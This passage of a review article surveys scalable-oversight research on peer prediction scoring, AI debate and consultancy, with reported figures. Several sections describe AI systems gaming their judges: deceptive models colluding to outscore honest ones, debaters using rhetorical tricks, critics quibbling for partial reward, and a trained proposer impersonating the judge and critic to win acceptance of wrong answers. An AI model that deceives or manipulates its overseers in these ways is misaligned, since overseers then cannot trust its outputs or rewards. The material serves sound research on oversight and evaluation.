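The evaluations varied the sizes of the expert and of the models it assessed. An ordinary judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction worked better as the gap widened, and it still worked at gaps of more than 100 times. The paper compares the expert to a juror. A juror who can solve the case alone learns little from a witness, but one who cannot has to rely on the witness, so a false statement does more damage to the juror's predictions and to the witness's score.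 The same pattern appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary RLHF, without being told to deceive.

The pattern is uneven in the detailed results. When an honest and a deceptive copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model competed, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, 77% with a 1.5-billion one, only 44% (worse than chance) with a 3-billion one, and 74% with a 7-billion one.

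Detecting honesty also differs from detecting correctness, since an honest model can be wrong. For individual answers, the correlation between peer prediction scores and correctness was 0.19 with the best expert, which had 0.5 billion parameters. With the 7-billion-parameter expert it was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher, while an ordinary judge of that size reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues explain that correlations are low when one measure is binary, but this would not make them negative.

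The scores are more useful when averaged over whole subjects. These averages had a correlation with accuracy of 0.50 overall and about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Larger Llama models also tended to get higher average scores than smaller ones. The method is therefore more plausible for ranking models in technical subjects than for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

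### Shared errors and the lone dissenter

In the example above, agreement on a rare answer scores 1.61 whether the answer is right or wrong. Two models that learned the same unusual misconception from similar training data would score as high as two that found the same surprising truth. Agreement on wrong answers is common even among answers from a single model. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports wrong-consensus rates of 42% to 60% on a set of graduate-level science questions, far above what a simple model of independent errors predicts.

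This method can penalize a system that is right when every other system is wrong. Suppose nine systems answer 1 to the square-root equation and one correctly answers 3. Because the mistake is common, the expert starts by giving each target a 90% chance of answering 1. If reading the correct solution lowers this to 60%, the correct system loses 0.41 for each of the nine targets. If reading a wrong solution raises it to 95%, the system that wrote it gains 0.05 for each target that made the same mistake.

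Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed source can overcome this problem by teaching the expert what the others will get wrong. A solution that includes the warning "many people forget to check −2" might raise the expert's estimate for 1 above 90%. But even complete certainty would give the correct system only log(1/0.9), or 0.11 per target, and a wrong solution could get that too. The expert would also have to understand the explanation, but the method is appealing because the expert can be weak.

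Prelec's rule may treat the lone dissenter better, but in small groups it can reward an answer simply for being different, because each respondent's own answer counts towards that answer's share. Suppose the ten respondents predict on average that 2% will answer 3. The one who answers 3 is 10% of the group, so the answer score, which is one part of the total, is log(0.10/0.02) = 1.61. A dissenter who answered 7 would get the same answer score if the average prediction for 7 were 2%. In a group of 64, a lone answer makes up only 1.6%, and the same predictions give it −0.25.

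Qiu and colleagues also tested groups with more deceivers. With an expert of 7 billion parameters, deceptive copies outscored honest ones once they made up half of a group of four. With an expert of 0.36 billion parameters, honest copies still scored higher when half the group deceived, but results were mixed when three of the four did. With this smaller expert, a single copy that switched from honesty to deception lowered its own score on average in every mixture. This result is encouraging for a system acting alone, but the theorems do not rule out coordinated deception, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

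### When "yes" means "no"

If every system in the yes-or-no example reverses its answers and the expert knows it, each answer reveals as much about the others as before, so everyone still averages 0.19. The first theorem allows this because it rules out only equilibria that score higher than honesty. Even a single system that reverses its answers may avoid the −0.64 penalty if the expert works out the reversal from the earlier questions in its prompt.

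Scoring several questions together may not solve the problem. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) studied this approach, which does not require respondents to predict one another or the designer to know their prior beliefs. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied a version of it to language models in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*. One model answers questions, and three others judge each answer right or wrong. The reviewers earn rewards based on how their verdicts relate to one another.

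Suppose two reviewers assess eight answers, which the scheme splits into two groups of four. For each group, it multiplies the number of answers both reviewers call right by the number both call wrong. It then subtracts the number only the first calls right times the number only the second calls right. If the reviewers agree that two answers in each group are right and two are wrong, each group's result is 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4. The score is the product of the two groups' results, here 16. A reviewer who calls every answer right gets 0 for each group and so scores 0. But a reviewer who reverses every verdict gets −4 for each group, which also gives a score of 16.

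Chen and colleagues therefore prove that honesty is the best strategy only up to such swaps. They keep the reviewers near honest behaviour by starting them there and limiting how far they can move. They also assume that reviewers' errors are independent given the true answer, because each reviewer runs separately. But models that learned from similar text can make the same mistake without communicating, so running them separately does not guarantee independent errors.

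In their experiments, repeated rounds of this scoring adjusted the probabilities the three reviewers gave to their verdicts, without retraining the models. The reviewers' majority vote was 87.0% accurate on hard school science questions, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative method, and 70.7% accurate on a broad knowledge test, compared with 60.0%. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 18.1% to 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The method seems to combine knowledge the models already have, so it may help least on questions beyond their knowledge, where oversight is most needed.

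### Training a model against its own surprise

A real model may be far from equilibrium. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory alone would support evaluating only models trained on the peer prediction reward. Their results on models without that training are experimental, and the theorems do not explain them.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses Prelec's score during training to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to adopt the user's opinion. Each prompt contained a true-or-false question and a user's opinion. A 3-billion-parameter model answered each prompt 64 times, each time also predicting what percentage of people would answer "true". The 64 responses took the place of Prelec's respondents, so training needed no correct answers.

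On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user's opinion was added fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. A reward based on the correct answers did about as well. Mytsyk and colleagues also tried three related scoring rules. Only one of them reduced sycophancy, and like Prelec's rule, it rewards rarer answers more. They conjecture that this extra reward matters more than having a truthful equilibrium, though they tested the rules on only one dataset and trained each version once.

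Mytsyk and colleagues prove that an honest response earns more on average than a sycophantic one in a large enough group, but not that training will produce honesty. Early in training, the model's predictions are poor, so responses that all follow the user can be more common than predicted and earn a reward. If all 64 responses then agree and predict that agreement with certainty, each earns 0 and training stops changing the model. Two of the runs ended up giving a single answer in this way, including one that left out the reward for accurate predictions. Honest answers and reversed answers also score the same, so the model's starting point determines which of them it learns to give. Mytsyk and colleagues expect an ordinary chatbot to start close enough to honesty, but one that had already learned to deceive might not.

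### Asking whether two outputs share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, replace the expert's probabilities with a simpler test. They show a model two outputs, such as two summaries, and ask whether both describe the same article. The score is the share of same-article pairs the model accepts plus the share of different-article pairs it rejects, minus 1. If it accepts 90% of the same-article pairs and rejects 80% of the others, the score is 0.7. A summary that says only "the article discusses several issues" could fit any article, so the model might accept every pair containing it, giving 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

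The researchers tested this method on ten translation, summarising and peer-review tasks. For each one, they instructed about 30 versions of a model to work faithfully, change the style, distort the content or make little effort. They measured how often a pair of faithful outputs scored higher than a pair with one bad output, where 50% is chance. The average was 73%, against 66% for the same model acting as a quality judge with reference material. Peer review was much harder, at 54%. When the researchers added superficial patterns, such as odd capital letters, to Reddit summaries, the method stayed between 71% and 76%, while the judge ranged from 54% to 67%.

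These attacks only disguised the text. Robertson and Koyejo did not test a system that tries to maximise overlap, for example by packing its summary with every name and date in the article. Such a summary would be easy to match but unpleasant to read. The protection also depends on how well the model recognises matches. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) finds that scores based on mutual information resist manipulation only to within the error in estimating that information.

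*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) scores a system against its own repeated answers, without using other systems. The system answers a question twice and loses 1 point if the answers differ. If they match, the scheme samples the system's answers to randomly chosen questions until one matches the original answer, and the system scores the number of samples minus 1. A system that gives the same answer to every question scores 0. If a system gives a particular answer to one question in ten, it scores 9 points on average when it repeats that answer.

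This score measures how much information an answer gives about which question the system was answering. A system that always answers 1 to the square-root equation therefore gets the same score as one that always answers 3, if each gives its answer equally often to other questions.

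## Judges shown debates between fixed models

Unlike peer prediction, debate depends on a judge. The easiest way to test whether debate helps the judge is to use existing models without training them to debate. Researchers tell an existing model which answer to defend, show the transcript to a person or a weaker model, and count how often that judge reaches the right verdict.

### The early history, 2023 to 2024

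The first encouraging results came from a reading test in which the debaters could see a long story and the judge could not. With people as debaters, Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. With AI debaters, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after consultancy, and they rated the AI debaters well below people at answering their opponents' arguments. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a clear gain from AI debaters on the same kind of test. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate, and model judges 48%, 54% and 76%. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested models as judges on nine tasks, in six of which the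 judge could see everything the debaters could. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. It clearly beat a judge who answered alone only where the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, and elsewhere it helped a little or not at all. Most of the early gain therefore came from debaters passing on evidence that the judge lacked.

Consultancy was also easy to beat, because half the consultants had to defend a wrong answer. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose its own answer in that 2024 study, the judge found it equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. When the debater chose its answer and faced an opponent, the judge accepted far fewer of its wrong answers and slightly fewer of its right ones.

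### Measuring how far a protocol favours the truth

Judge accuracy can be misleading even without a weak rival to compare against. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) describe a hypothetical judge that believes whatever the AI tells it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. This judge would therefore be more than 90% accurate without providing any oversight, since the AI would earn the same reward if it started lying.

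They propose the agent score difference instead. For each question, they run the same protocol twice, once with the AI arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for a false one. Each time, they record the probability that the judge gives to whichever answer the AI defended. The agent score difference is

log P(true answer, when the AI defends it) − log P(false answer, when the AI defends it).

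If the judge gives 0.8 to the true answer and 0.6 to the false one, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. A judge who believes everything gives 1 both times and scores 0.

Sudhir and colleagues mostly use a quadratic score instead of the logarithm in their experiments. The difference is then twice the gap between the two probabilities, which is twice the reward gap if we treat the judge's probability as its chance of accepting the answer. They used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, as the AI.

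| Protocol | Agent score difference | Implied reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Judge decides alone, and the AI scores by agreeing with it | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Judge reads one argument from the AI | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy, where the judge can ask questions (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

Debate did best, but it widened the gap by less than a tenth compared with a judge who heard no arguments. Consultancy, in which the judge could question the AI, did much worse than the judge alone, apparently because the AI used the conversation to persuade the judge of either answer. If debate had been compared only with consultancy, it would have looked about four times as good, although the judge's own knowledge already provided most of that advantage.

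The experiment was small, and its false arguments came from models instructed to argue for a false answer. A system with its own reasons to deceive might do this better. The score is also an average, and Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases too, since a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge could cause a disaster.

### When a critic helps a model judge

Elasky and colleagues gave their judges all the information the debaters had and let the consultant defend its own answer, so neither hidden evidence nor forced lying could explain a gain. In each debate, a proposer solves a problem, and a critic, which is a copy of the same model, reads the solution and decides whether to agree. The two then give two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles,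 in which the solver infers a rule from examples and produces a grid that follows it. Programs can check both kinds of answer, so the researchers could grade every verdict.

The judges were scored by macro-F1, a measure that gives a lower score to a judge that favours one verdict. The F1 for correct answers is twice the number of correct answers the judge accepts, divided by the sum of the number of correct answers and the total number of answers it accepts. The F1 for wrong answers is calculated the same way, with rejections in place of acceptances, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 80 of 100 answers are correct and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 80%, but its F1 is 0.89 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

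The table shows the five pairings. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked something out for itself, according to a review of the transcripts.

| Task | Debaters and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Judge did its own checking: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
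| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (may be chance) | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (may be chance) | 67%, 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |

In the three pairings that improved, the judges endorsed wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Those percentages seem to be shares of all verdicts. If so, a fall of 7 points means the judge caught more than a quarter of the bad programs it would otherwise have passed, since the larger Qwen model got only 26% of its programs wrong. For training, endorsing fewer wrong answers is more useful than rejecting fewer correct ones, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat it.

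Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the judges on these three pairings gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Sudhir and colleagues had also found that the number of turns hardly mattered, as had Kenton and colleagues in their 2024 study. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that their school mathematics problems may be too simple to need the extra exchanges on which the PSPACE theorem relies. One answer, one critique and one verdict seem to be enough for labelling finished answers.

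The size of debate's gain over consultancy depends on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first Qwen pairing was 7.3 points instead of 14.0, mostly because the judge did better after consultancy. Elasky and colleagues treat the lower figure as more robust. They also checked whether debate's advantage came only from using more computation. On the programming tasks, adding a second independent consultant did not eliminate that advantage.

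They explain why some pairings gained and others didn't with a two-part condition they call a "usable advantage". The critic must classify answers better than the judge does from reading the answer alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims. Neither part held in the two pairings without a gain. The critic was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points better in the small Qwen one. The gpt-oss judge also largely stopped checking once it had a critic.

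Every model in the study was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including in the pairings where debate failed, so this advantage is not enough to make debate work. The judge relies on the difference between the critic and itself. A developer could measure that difference before relying on debate, at least where correct answers are available for a sample of questions. But the study covered only five pairings, and since both parts of the condition failed together, it cannot show whether debate would fail if only one part did.

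### Mathematics and the capability threshold

A few weeks later, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues rewrote an online summary of this work and added mathematics. They now count eight combinations of task and model pair and report gains over consultancy on five. They also now say that debate helps when the judge is above a capability threshold that varies with the subject. Judges below it summarise arguments, and make elementary arithmetic mistakes when they do try to check one.

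The two descriptions overlap, since the threshold is the point at which a judge starts to act as a checker. The new one is harder to apply because the same gpt-oss judge gains from debate in mathematics but not in programming, so its threshold could not have been determined from a general ranking of models. The May paper found that a judge's raw ability did not predict which pairings gained from debate, and its test comparing critic with judge remains the more specific guide.

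The mathematics results are also less favourable than the count suggests. The table gives the judges' macro-F1 on about 740 problems per pairing.

| Debaters and judge | Answer only | Answer and one critique | Full debate | Full consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 | 0.535 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 | 0.682 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 | 0.541 |

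In every row, the judge did worse after hearing the proposer defend its answer than after reading the answer alone. For gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by 6 points but did no better than the bare answer, so the critic only made up for the harm done by the defence. In the first row, a critique still helped by about 7 points, roughly half the gain over consultancy.

Other figures cast doubt on how much the judges check the critic's work. The stronger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it identifies correctly, was 0.875 on questions where the critic was right and 0.466 where the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is because the critic errs on harder questions. Even so, Elasky and colleagues think that much of the benefit probably comes from the critic's superior ability and that the judge is mostly "rubber stamping". The judges nearly always worked through the problem in their transcripts,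 but a judge can do this and still adopt the critic's conclusion. In each pairing, the critic and the judge also come from the same family of models, so they may miss the same errors.

One commenter objected that macro-F1 might favour debate. Suppose half the answers are correct and two judges guess at random, but one accepts 50% of answers and the other, persuaded by a consultant, accepts 90%. Neither can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, yet the first has a macro-F1 of 0.50 and the second about 0.40. Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect accounts for about 1 of the 14 points in the first programming pairing. They then recalculated all the results with Youden's J, which is the same as the reward gap. Debate kept its advantage on all five pairings that had gained in macro-F1.

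Balanced accuracy rises by half as much as J, so their figures for it imply that debate widened the reward gap, compared with consultancy, by 26 to 29 percentage points on the three original pairings and by 12 to 13 points on the two in mathematics. Those are large increases in what a proposer would gain by being right, as long as the critic behaves as it did in the experiment.

### People with mistaken beliefs

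People bring their own opinions to a debate. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a NeurIPS 2026 paper, Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false, about each of ten little-known scientific and technical topics. They tried to recruit participants so that about half held a true general belief about their topic and half a false one. Someone who thinks that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, for example, is likely to accept a false statement about American policy towards them in the 1970s.

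Each of the 507 participants took part in one of five versions of the experiment. In the basic version, participants chose between the two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater spoke three times, in at most 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy version, where a single copy argued for an assigned statement and answered questions, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

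People in the debate group began 8.7 points below the 50% expected from guessing between two statements, because their false beliefs steered them to false statements. If the debate had merely confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen by 8.7 points, more than half of the 16.3-point gain. The consultancy group began near 50%, so guessing would have barely changed its accuracy. Comparing accuracy before and after a debate therefore credits the debate with any recovery from a below-chance start.

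The final figures, 57.6% and 48.8%, make a fairer comparison. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small a 9-point difference could be chance. In a third version, people read a debate on one statement and answered a question about another statement on the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a smaller rise to a similar final score, though this result was not statistically distinguishable from guessing. Debate probably does help people with such questions, but by closer to 8 points than 16. If the truthful side wins 57.6% of the time, the reward gap between it and the other side is about 15 points.

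*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) addressed a similar question about COVID-19, using judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Both groups reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with consultancy, and the mainstream group benefited more. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after the exchange, confidence rose by 20.0% with consultancy and 9.9% with debate.

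A judge's confidence after a debate can indicate whether the verdict is right. Carro and colleagues pooled participants who judged a debate alone with those who went on to discuss it. After reading the debate, 61.3% of the pool were right. Among the 27.6% who were at least 85% confident, 75.0% were right. A developer could use only the confident verdicts as training rewards, provided that debaters did not learn to make judges confident in wrong verdicts.

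### Juries, and models as judges

Carro and colleagues also combined their human judges into small groups. When they counted the votes of people who had read the same debate, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. When they weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These were the best results in the study, but they came from regrouping existing answers, and the groups again started below chance. Discussing the debate changed accuracy little, from 63.0% to 62.2% for people who talked with other people and from 54.3% to 57.1% for people who talked with two AI models.

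Debates had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. When given no instruction about what to believe, most judges started at 84% to 93% accuracy, presumably because the facts were in their training data. After a debate, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall was not quite statistically significant, and Google's small Gemma model fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers told the models to hold a true or a false general belief, debate mostly reinforced Claude Sonnet 4's initial view, making it more accurate if the belief was true and less accurate if it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved in both cases, rising from 50.3% to 60.1% overall.

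Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is moderate. Sonnet 4 may be too close to Opus 4.5 to learn from it, and Gemma may be too weak to assess its arguments. Human judges, who had the most to learn, improved. The researchers did not vary the gap directly, and they note that a model told both to answer from an assigned belief and to revise it for good reasons may simply be following conflicting instructions.

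Juries of models did worse than juries of people. When three copies of Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during discussion. When the judges did not have to agree, a judge who was the only one with the right verdict abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was the only one with the wrong verdict switched 17.7% of the time. Adding more copies of one model did not help. Seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion, but they also had different personas, so the improvement may have come from mixing models, mixing personas or both.

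### Rhetoric and deference

These debaters argued in their ordinary style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one side uses tricks. Models debated who was guilty in four detective stories with known culprits, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both had to stick to the facts of the story. For each story, the researchers made one plain debate and 16 in which one side used a trick, such as repeating an early impression to anchor the judge, writing at greater length, using professional jargon or slipping in logical fallacies. The opening statements and the other side's speeches stayed the same.

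Each of 369 participants judged one of the 68 debates. On average, a trick moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick moved at least one of six model judges towards the side using it and moved none away. The 8.6 points therefore does not represent the effect of an average attempt at rhetoric, but training would also select for whatever works on the judge.

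Noticing the trick seemed to help people resist it. The 88 people who correctly identified the side with the slanted arguments voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. The study never had both sides use tricks at once, so it doesn't show whether the tricks would cancel out.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, a larger gap than any trick appeared to cause. The truthful side spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two, so with only four stories, the gap might come from two of them being easier to solve.

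A judge's belief about the AI can matter as much as the AI's style. A person checking a capable system usually expects it to be right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that the AI was correct most of the time but not always, and chose questions on which it was right 75% of the time. The questions covered law, medicine and the little-known artificial language Lojban. In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, once alone and once after talking to the AI. Half first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers, a kind of one-round debate.

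People's accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, but always accepting the AI's answer would have given 75%. Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall, though it made people less inclined to move towards the AI's answer and more accurate on the questions where the AI was wrong. This agrees with the results for model judges, which gained from debate mainly by accepting fewer wrong answers.

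The second study gave people much more time, paying 106 freelancers to research 48 questions each for about 20 minutes a question after seeing the AI's answer. Half also got a list of AI-written questions to look into. Accuracy was 73% with the list, 74% without it, and 73% for a separate group of ten who never saw any AI output. The freelancers were more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong and even when a correct answer earned them an extra $15. They seem to have treated each claim that checked out as a sign that the conclusion was right. Such a judge would struggle with a long argument that has one wrong step, because nearly every claim in it checks out.

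Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people assisted by a model outperformed both the model and unassisted people. On factual questions, people who talked to the model for longer did worse. The assisted people may have succeeded partly by answering what they knew and otherwise trusting the model. That strategy becomes less useful as models come to know everything their judges know.

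### Debaters selected for persuasiveness

None of the debaters described so far gained anything by winning. Khan and colleagues came closest to changing this by having a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and a second model, which like the judge could not see the story, choose the most persuasive. In a tournament of 20 debaters made in this and similar ways, debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters that were more persuasive overall. More persuasive consultants, however, made the judge less accurate. Sudhir and colleagues, using their own scores, also found that more persuasive models gained more by telling the truth in debate, but they found no clear trend for consultancy.

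This is the best evidence from fixed models that competition might keep working as persuasion improves. But choosing among 16 drafts doesn't change the model, so it can find only arguments the model would already write. Reinforcement learning changes the model over many rounds and can lead it to arguments that no draft contained. Khan and colleagues' judges also had a tool that marked which quotations appeared in the story, so a debater had little to gain by inventing evidence. Kenton and colleagues state in their 2024 study that such experiments give no direct evidence about debate as a training method.

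Elasky and colleagues' results may depend heavily on the fact that their critics were not rewarded for objecting. The critics mostly erred by agreeing with wrong answers and seldom invented faults in right ones, whereas a critic rewarded for every rejection has an incentive to object even to right answers. The judge that followed its critic on both right and wrong stances did well because the critic was sincere, but a critic that had learned to object to everything would easily mislead it. The commenter who questioned macro-F1 similarly complained that a critic free to agree is a grading aid and not an adversary. Elasky and colleagues accept that their design is not adversarial. They plan to train models under a zero-sum rule and also under one that gives a reward when the two sides disagree and penalises both when they agree on a wrong answer.

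Liu and colleagues likewise had to instruct their debaters to use jargon and fallacies. They did not study whether a model would develop such habits without being told to, as the critics in Google DeepMind's training runs developed theirs.

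## Training when judges can be exploited

The next experiments reward models for winning over the judge, which also gives them a reason to learn how to fool it.

### Debaters with assigned answers

The first clear success used the reading test in which the debaters can see a story and the judge cannot. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model defend an assigned answer against a copy of itself. Each side spoke twice. At each turn, the researchers sampled two versions of a speech, played the debate out from both, and trained the model to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they first trained on the verdicts of human judges because without this training it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

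Training raised the debater's win rate against its own earlier and later versions from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Consultants trained without an opponent also grew more persuasive, convincing the judge 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the judge became no more accurate. By the end, the debater was quoting almost twice as much of the story, while 98% of the text the consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained one (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

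The debaters' replies to each other added little to the judge's accuracy. Averaged over training, the judge's accuracy was 68% after hearing one consultant, 72% when the researchers averaged its verdicts on two separate consultants, one for each answer, 75% when it read both consultants together, and 77% with debate. So seven of the nine points that debate gained over a single consultant came from having a case for each side, and at most two came from training and arguing against an opponent. The judge was just as accurate in debates with a single round, where nobody could reply, as in debates with two.

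Because the researchers assigned the answers, this experiment could not show whether debate teaches a model to give better ones.

### A proposer, a critic and a frozen judge

The Google DeepMind study by Kenton and colleagues tested this. One model, about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both roles and learns from both. As proposer it solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and as critic it comments on the solution. Each role has private reasoning that the other role and the judge never see. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stays frozen during training. As before, the proposer earns r, its share of the judge's eight votes on the final answer, and the critic earns 1 − r.

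Averaging eight of the judge's votes makes the reward less noisy. If the judge has a 70% chance of accepting a solution, a single vote gives 0 or 1, while the average of eight votes typically differs from 0.7 by about 0.16.

The judge itself solves 66.7% of the held-out problems. The model in training starts slightly below that level and soon passes it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them for training in only one comparison run, which shows roughly how well the same model could have done with a perfect reward.

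| What set the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge's votes after a critique | 74.7% | 4 |
| The answer key | 77.3% | 1 |

Even without a critic, training with the judge produced a model about 6 points better at the task than the judge. Adding the critic gained another 2.1 points, closing 45% of the gap to the run trained with the answer key. That percentage is rough because it rests on a single answer-key run. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% chance that debate's peak is higher, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

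Without a critic, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, and the judge's performance held up for much longer. A developer with no answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, and so cannot know when to stop training. A method that holds its peak accuracy is therefore more useful in practice than one that reaches a slightly higher peak and then falls.

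Debate took longer to reach the same point. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each training batch trained the proposer to solve problems.

They also looked for the cycles that Irving and colleagues worried about, in which debaters forget old skills. They matched each version of the proposer against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic. The proposer kept improving for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%, with no clear cycling afterwards. But it is unclear whether the two had reached a good equilibrium or just got stuck. Accuracy stayed below that of the answer-key run, and the researchers do not know why.

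### What the proposer learned

Without a critic, the proposer began posing as the judge or an imaginary critic in its solutions. About 90% of its solutions did this 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one of the problems, a boss adds letters numbered 1 to 9, in order, to the top of a pile during the day, while a secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch the secretary mentions only that letter 8 is done. The task is to count the possible orders for the typing after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch and answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 remain. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive after some of the remaining letters are done. If k of the first seven letters remain, there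 are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up over all the choices gives the correct answer, 704.

The proposer followed its wrong answer with a long commentary that included the remark "Bob can't find flaws". Bob was the critic's name in the instructions, but no critic took part in this run. The judge retraced the argument, repeated the assumption and accepted the answer.

With a real critic, the late-stage proposer did not do this. It still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem faulty.

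### What the critic learned

Against the standard judge, the trained critic had two main habits. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped or claims it had not justified, and these objections convinced the judge. It also quibbled over the wording of the problem, asking for instance whether the numbers should be real or complex. These quibbles rarely won a majority of the eight votes but sometimes won a few. Two votes give the critic a reward of 0.25, so it can gain from a quibble even when most votes go against it.

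Kenton and colleagues give an example of each kind of objection. In one, the proposer gave about 15.86 as the smallest value of an expression because it took the minimum to lie at a certain boundary. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that no suitable numbers reach that boundary, and the judge checked this and rejected the answer. The true minimum is about 15.97, so the error was less than 1%, and a reader who only asked whether the answer looked reasonable would have missed it. In the other, the proposer correctly solved a problem about logarithms, but the critic claimed it had made a decisive error in handling a special case. The judge worked through the case, correctly found no error, and dismissed the objection.

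The critic developed these habits even when its instructions told it to be fair.

### The advantage of speaking last

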